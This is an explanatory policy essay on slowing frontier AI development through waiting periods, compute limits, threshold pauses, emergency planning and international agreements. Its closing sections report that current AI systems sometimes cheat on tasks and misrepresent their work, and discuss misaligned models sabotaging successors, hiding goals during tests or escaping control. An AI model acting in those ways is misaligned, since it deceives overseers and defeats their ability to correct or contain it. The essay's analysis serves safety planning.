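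Most of the detailed proposals limit something easier to check, such as how soon a company may use a new model to help build the next one. Amodei recommends a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. The AI Futures Project suggests nine months.

A regulator would need to know when each model finished training and what the company used it for afterwards. Auditors inside the company would read records of the model's work and decide which jobs counted as AI research. If a company broke the rule, the regulator could fine it or stop the work. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic's June proposals for safety testing included fines that were tied to worldwide revenue and rose with repeated violations. Amodei also wants governments to be able to block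 dangerous models, including ones that companies use only internally. But Anthropic's 14-day rule is voluntary, so no regulator can fine the company for breaking it.

A waiting period sets a minimum generation time, which is how long one round of AI improving AI takes. The table shows how many days a round would last if work on the next one couldn't start until the wait ended.

| Round without a wait | With a 14-day wait | With a 90-day wait | With a nine-month wait |
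|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 194 | 270 | 450 |
| 30 days | 44 | 120 | 300 |
| 7 days | 21 | 97 | 277 |

A fourteen-day waiting period adds only 8% to a six-month round but triples the length of a one-week round, so it slows a fast takeoff much more than a slow one. The AI Futures Project points out that people who don't expect a fast takeoff therefore have less reason to oppose the waiting period.

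In practice the delay would be shorter than the table implies, because researchers would keep working with the previous model. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates the effect of three measures:

| Measure | Delay to AI that can do all AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90-day wait from January 2027 | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
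| 14-day wait throughout takeoff | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| Starting one main training run six weeks late | 2 to 3 days for dangerous abilities in general | |

The last row describes what Anthropic has done with its next model. The delay is small because research continues in the meantime, though Lifland thinks his model slightly underestimates the delay. He works at the AI Futures Project, which in August gave very low odds to the speed-up that METR later estimated. The order of the three measures is therefore more trustworthy than the exact numbers.

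The training delay may have done more to improve security than to slow AI progress. The Straits Times reports that the delay let Anthropic move staff to security work and fix over 18,000 issues in its internal systems. Outsiders can't tell how serious those issues were, but fewer weaknesses should make a model harder to steal.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström finds the 14-day commitment hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of Claude follow once self-improvement takes off. Fourteen days for each would total 84 days, less than half of the 180-day response in the grid example.

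Companies could also find ways around a waiting period. Amodei's version covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might release a series of small improvements and argue that none of them qualifies. It might label capabilities research as safety research. Or it could sell the new model to another firm, which would use it to produce training data and sell the data back. The AI Futures Project would ban companies from buying such data.

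### Limiting computing power instead

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes limiting the share of a company's computing power that goes into making AI more capable. The company would log every job on its chips, sort the jobs by purpose and publish the totals, which an independent auditor would check. In the paper's example, the share for work on capabilities falls from 64% to 19%, while the share for customers rises from 19% to 51%.

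They estimate that a 15% limit starting in January would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year, far longer than a 14-day wait would. But the limit works only if auditors can sort the jobs correctly, and a lot of research makes models both safer and more capable. The AI Futures Project has suggested reserving up to a quarter of computing power for safety research and making companies publish nearly all of that work. A company that disguised capability research as safety research would then have to share the results with its competitors. But companies might avoid testing safety methods on their best models, for fear of revealing how they built them.

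On 8 December a California senator introduced SB 27, which combines a limit on research computing with a waiting period for the largest developers. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) says both would apply from April 2027. That date is ambitious because the state's last AI safety law took 23 months from first bill to enforcement.

### How a threshold pause would work

A pause can be set to start only when an AI crosses some threshold, whereas a speed limit applies all the time. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that twelve companies had published safety policies. The policies METR first studied, in 2024, all used thresholds for dangerous abilities, such as automating AI research.

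A stricter version relies on a safety case, a company's argument that its new model won't cause serious harm or escape control. If the company can't convince outside auditors, it has to stop developing AI until it can. Regulators could also set a numerical limit on risk. The AI Futures Project's example is a 1% chance per month of existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of control.

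If three companies each ran that risk for 18 months, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 42%. The AI Futures Project calls the limit enormously high and compares it with the one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour that US regulators allow for aircraft. It chose 1% because it guesses that the total risk would be 75% at full speed and that the United States acting alone could reduce it only to about 40%. Auditors couldn't enforce such a limit precisely because nobody can reliably distinguish a 1% risk from a 5% risk.

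Regulators could enforce a pause by requiring companies to use all their working chips to serve customers. Auditors would only have to confirm that nobody was training or experimenting, which is easier than sorting research by purpose. Stopping a model's use can be quick. In June the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*. Anthropic could comply only by switching them off for everyone, and it said people could already reproduce the problem on rival systems. Switching off a product doesn't stop a company from building the next one. Chan and colleagues suggest arranging in advance with data-centre operators to pause particular research jobs, which would target the dangerous work and harm customers less.

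*Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) argues that a pause would probably start too late if it depended on auditors rejecting a safety case. Nobody knows how to show convincingly that a model capable of great harm is safe, so auditors would have to use their own judgement while under heavy pressure to approve. They might favour one company over another, or keep a pause in place for too long. Such a pause also would not address the risk that somebody steals and misuses a model its developer has decided not to release.

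Slow checks make the first of these problems worse. Suppose auditors need two months to reach a decision while AI improves at four times its old pace. By the time they order a pause, the company will have made as much progress as it used to make in eight months. The threshold must be at least that far below the dangerous level, and further if progress speeds up. A speed limit seems the better measure to start with, because it gains time even if nobody recognises the danger. It also gives auditors more time to decide whether a pause is necessary.

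### Planning for an emergency

People would lose less time in an emergency if they had already agreed what to do. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), found that governments and companies had no shared framework for recognising a loss of control and no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. The report recommends common definitions, regular exercises and rules for passing a warning to people with the power to act.

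Prevention has received much more attention than response. Gruetzemacher (2026) writes that very little research addresses what to do once an AI operates outside human control. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) suggests building on China's national emergency system, which already defines who is responsible for what in other disasters.

RAND has also run exercises in which participants respond to an imagined AI crisis. In one, described in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), participants prioritized rapid analysis of AI and cyber incidents, stronger infrastructure and a detailed plan written before the crisis. A later exercise, described in another *Infinite Potential* report (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), led to proposals for better biological surveillance and early warning. Such exercises are good at showing which decisions nobody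 has prepared for, but they can't show whether a plan would contain a real AI.

In the grid example with AI that thinks at 30 times human speed, the point of no return comes on day 128 and the response finishes on day 190. If governments and grid operators agreed on their plan in advance, they would avoid 60 days of negotiation and finish on day 130, still two days late. If practice also let them understand the problem in 20 days instead of 30, they would finish on day 120, eight days before the point of no return.

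A useful plan would have to specify who can order a data centre to stop, what evidence they need, and how hospitals and other essential services would manage without it. Stock exchanges set similar rules before they need to halt trading. People also have to make sure that the AI they want to stop can't interfere. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the risk.

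### If rivals carry on

The most common objection to slowing down is that competitors won't. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa gives a slowdown "zero chance" and doubts that even all the American companies would take part. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed in July by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, says that companies and countries are under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of AI development.

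A US law could solve the problem among American companies by binding them all at once, but it wouldn't bind Chinese ones. The AI Futures Project estimates that Chinese developers are four to eight months behind in raw ability. If American companies stopped, it thinks Chinese ones would need about a year to catch up, because they now learn a lot from American models and methods.

China could catch up sooner by stealing American models or training methods. If American companies race ahead with weak security, both countries might get the same dangerous AI at almost the same time. If the companies used a slowdown to improve security, the United States could even have a larger lead at the most dangerous stage.

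The AI Futures Project thinks the United States could gain at most about a year by acting alone. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years, and so would probably require an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to buy time for negotiations, and resume slowly if they failed. Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" but wants slower progress, cooperation with China on safety and continued limits on chip exports. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei also thinks the American lead is large enough for reasonable precautions. Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly about how long it would take to learn to build superintelligence safely. America's lead might be enough if it takes a year, but ten years would require an agreement.

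The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes such an agreement, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project presents this as a recommendation, not a forecast. Each side would need to check the other's data centres and look for hidden chips. The tools for this are still immature, so a hurried deal might require both countries to shut down most of their AI chips. Work on verification is therefore worth starting before anyone agrees to slow down.

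A government could also misuse the power to slow AI. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed rule might let officials hold back every company except one they favour. A fixed limit on computing power that applies equally to all companies would leave less room for this than case-by-case judgements about safety.

### Lost benefits and stockpiled chips

Slower progress would also delay cures and other benefits. Suppose a one-year delay caused ten million deaths, about as many as cancer now causes each year. With a world population of just over eight billion, the delay would save more lives than it lost, on average, if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than about an eighth of a percentage point. People who think the risk is tiny, or that a delay wouldn't reduce it, can reasonably oppose a delay. A delay would cause fewer deaths if people got many of the benefits from existing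 models, which companies could offer more widely by moving chips from research to customers.

Unused progress can build up during a pause too. The world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. In the growth model with Forethought's central values, this growth would make software progress about 1.4 times as fast at the end of a one-year pause, and about twice as fast at the end of a two-year pause. Larger training runs and ideas that people had during the pause would speed it up further. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) thinks it would be a mistake to stop and then restart from a worse position, and prefers adjusting the pace as conditions change.

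Letting companies use their chips to serve customers doesn't remove this danger, because they can move the chips back to research overnight. Regulators could reduce the danger by lifting the limit gradually. The AI Futures Project worries more about long international agreements, which could leave enough spare computing power for a very fast takeoff if they collapsed. For that case, it proposes that each side be able to destroy the other's chips. That might discourage cheating, but it would also create a new way for a dispute between governments to become a crisis.

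### Could AI do the defensive work?

If AI can speed up dangerous research, it might speed up safety research just as much. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems, working alone, have already found better solutions to one safety research problem than human experts did. In some situations, the systems also predict more accurately than experts which research ideas will work.

Success on one problem is weak evidence about failures that nobody has noticed or that a more capable model hides during tests. AI can test many ideas quickly when a clear score shows which ones work, but nobody has such a score for whether a superintelligence has secret goals.

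Chan and colleagues add that today's AI systems sometimes cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work, and that the problem of reliably using AI to oversee other AI is still unsolved. So people would have to check much of the safety research themselves.

If that checking is slow, safety research will speed up less than research whose results are easy to score. Suppose AI works at 30 times human speed and can do 95% of the work of making models more capable, but only 80% of the safety work. Capability research would become about 12 times as fast, and safety research only 4.4 times. Slowing capability research would close this gap, but assigning more AIs to safety wouldn't, because they would still be waiting for people to judge their work.

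People also need to be able to trust the AI that does the work. Chan and colleagues warn that a misaligned system could sabotage its successors, and the AI Futures Project intends its nine-month rule partly to delay the point when AI could do this. Older models would do safety research more slowly, but people would have had nine more months to study their behavior.

Chan and colleagues think computer defences could keep pace with attacks by other people's AI, but that vaccines would lag behind a new virus because people still have to make and distribute them. Governments could shorten that delay by paying for factories and medical supplies before an outbreak starts.
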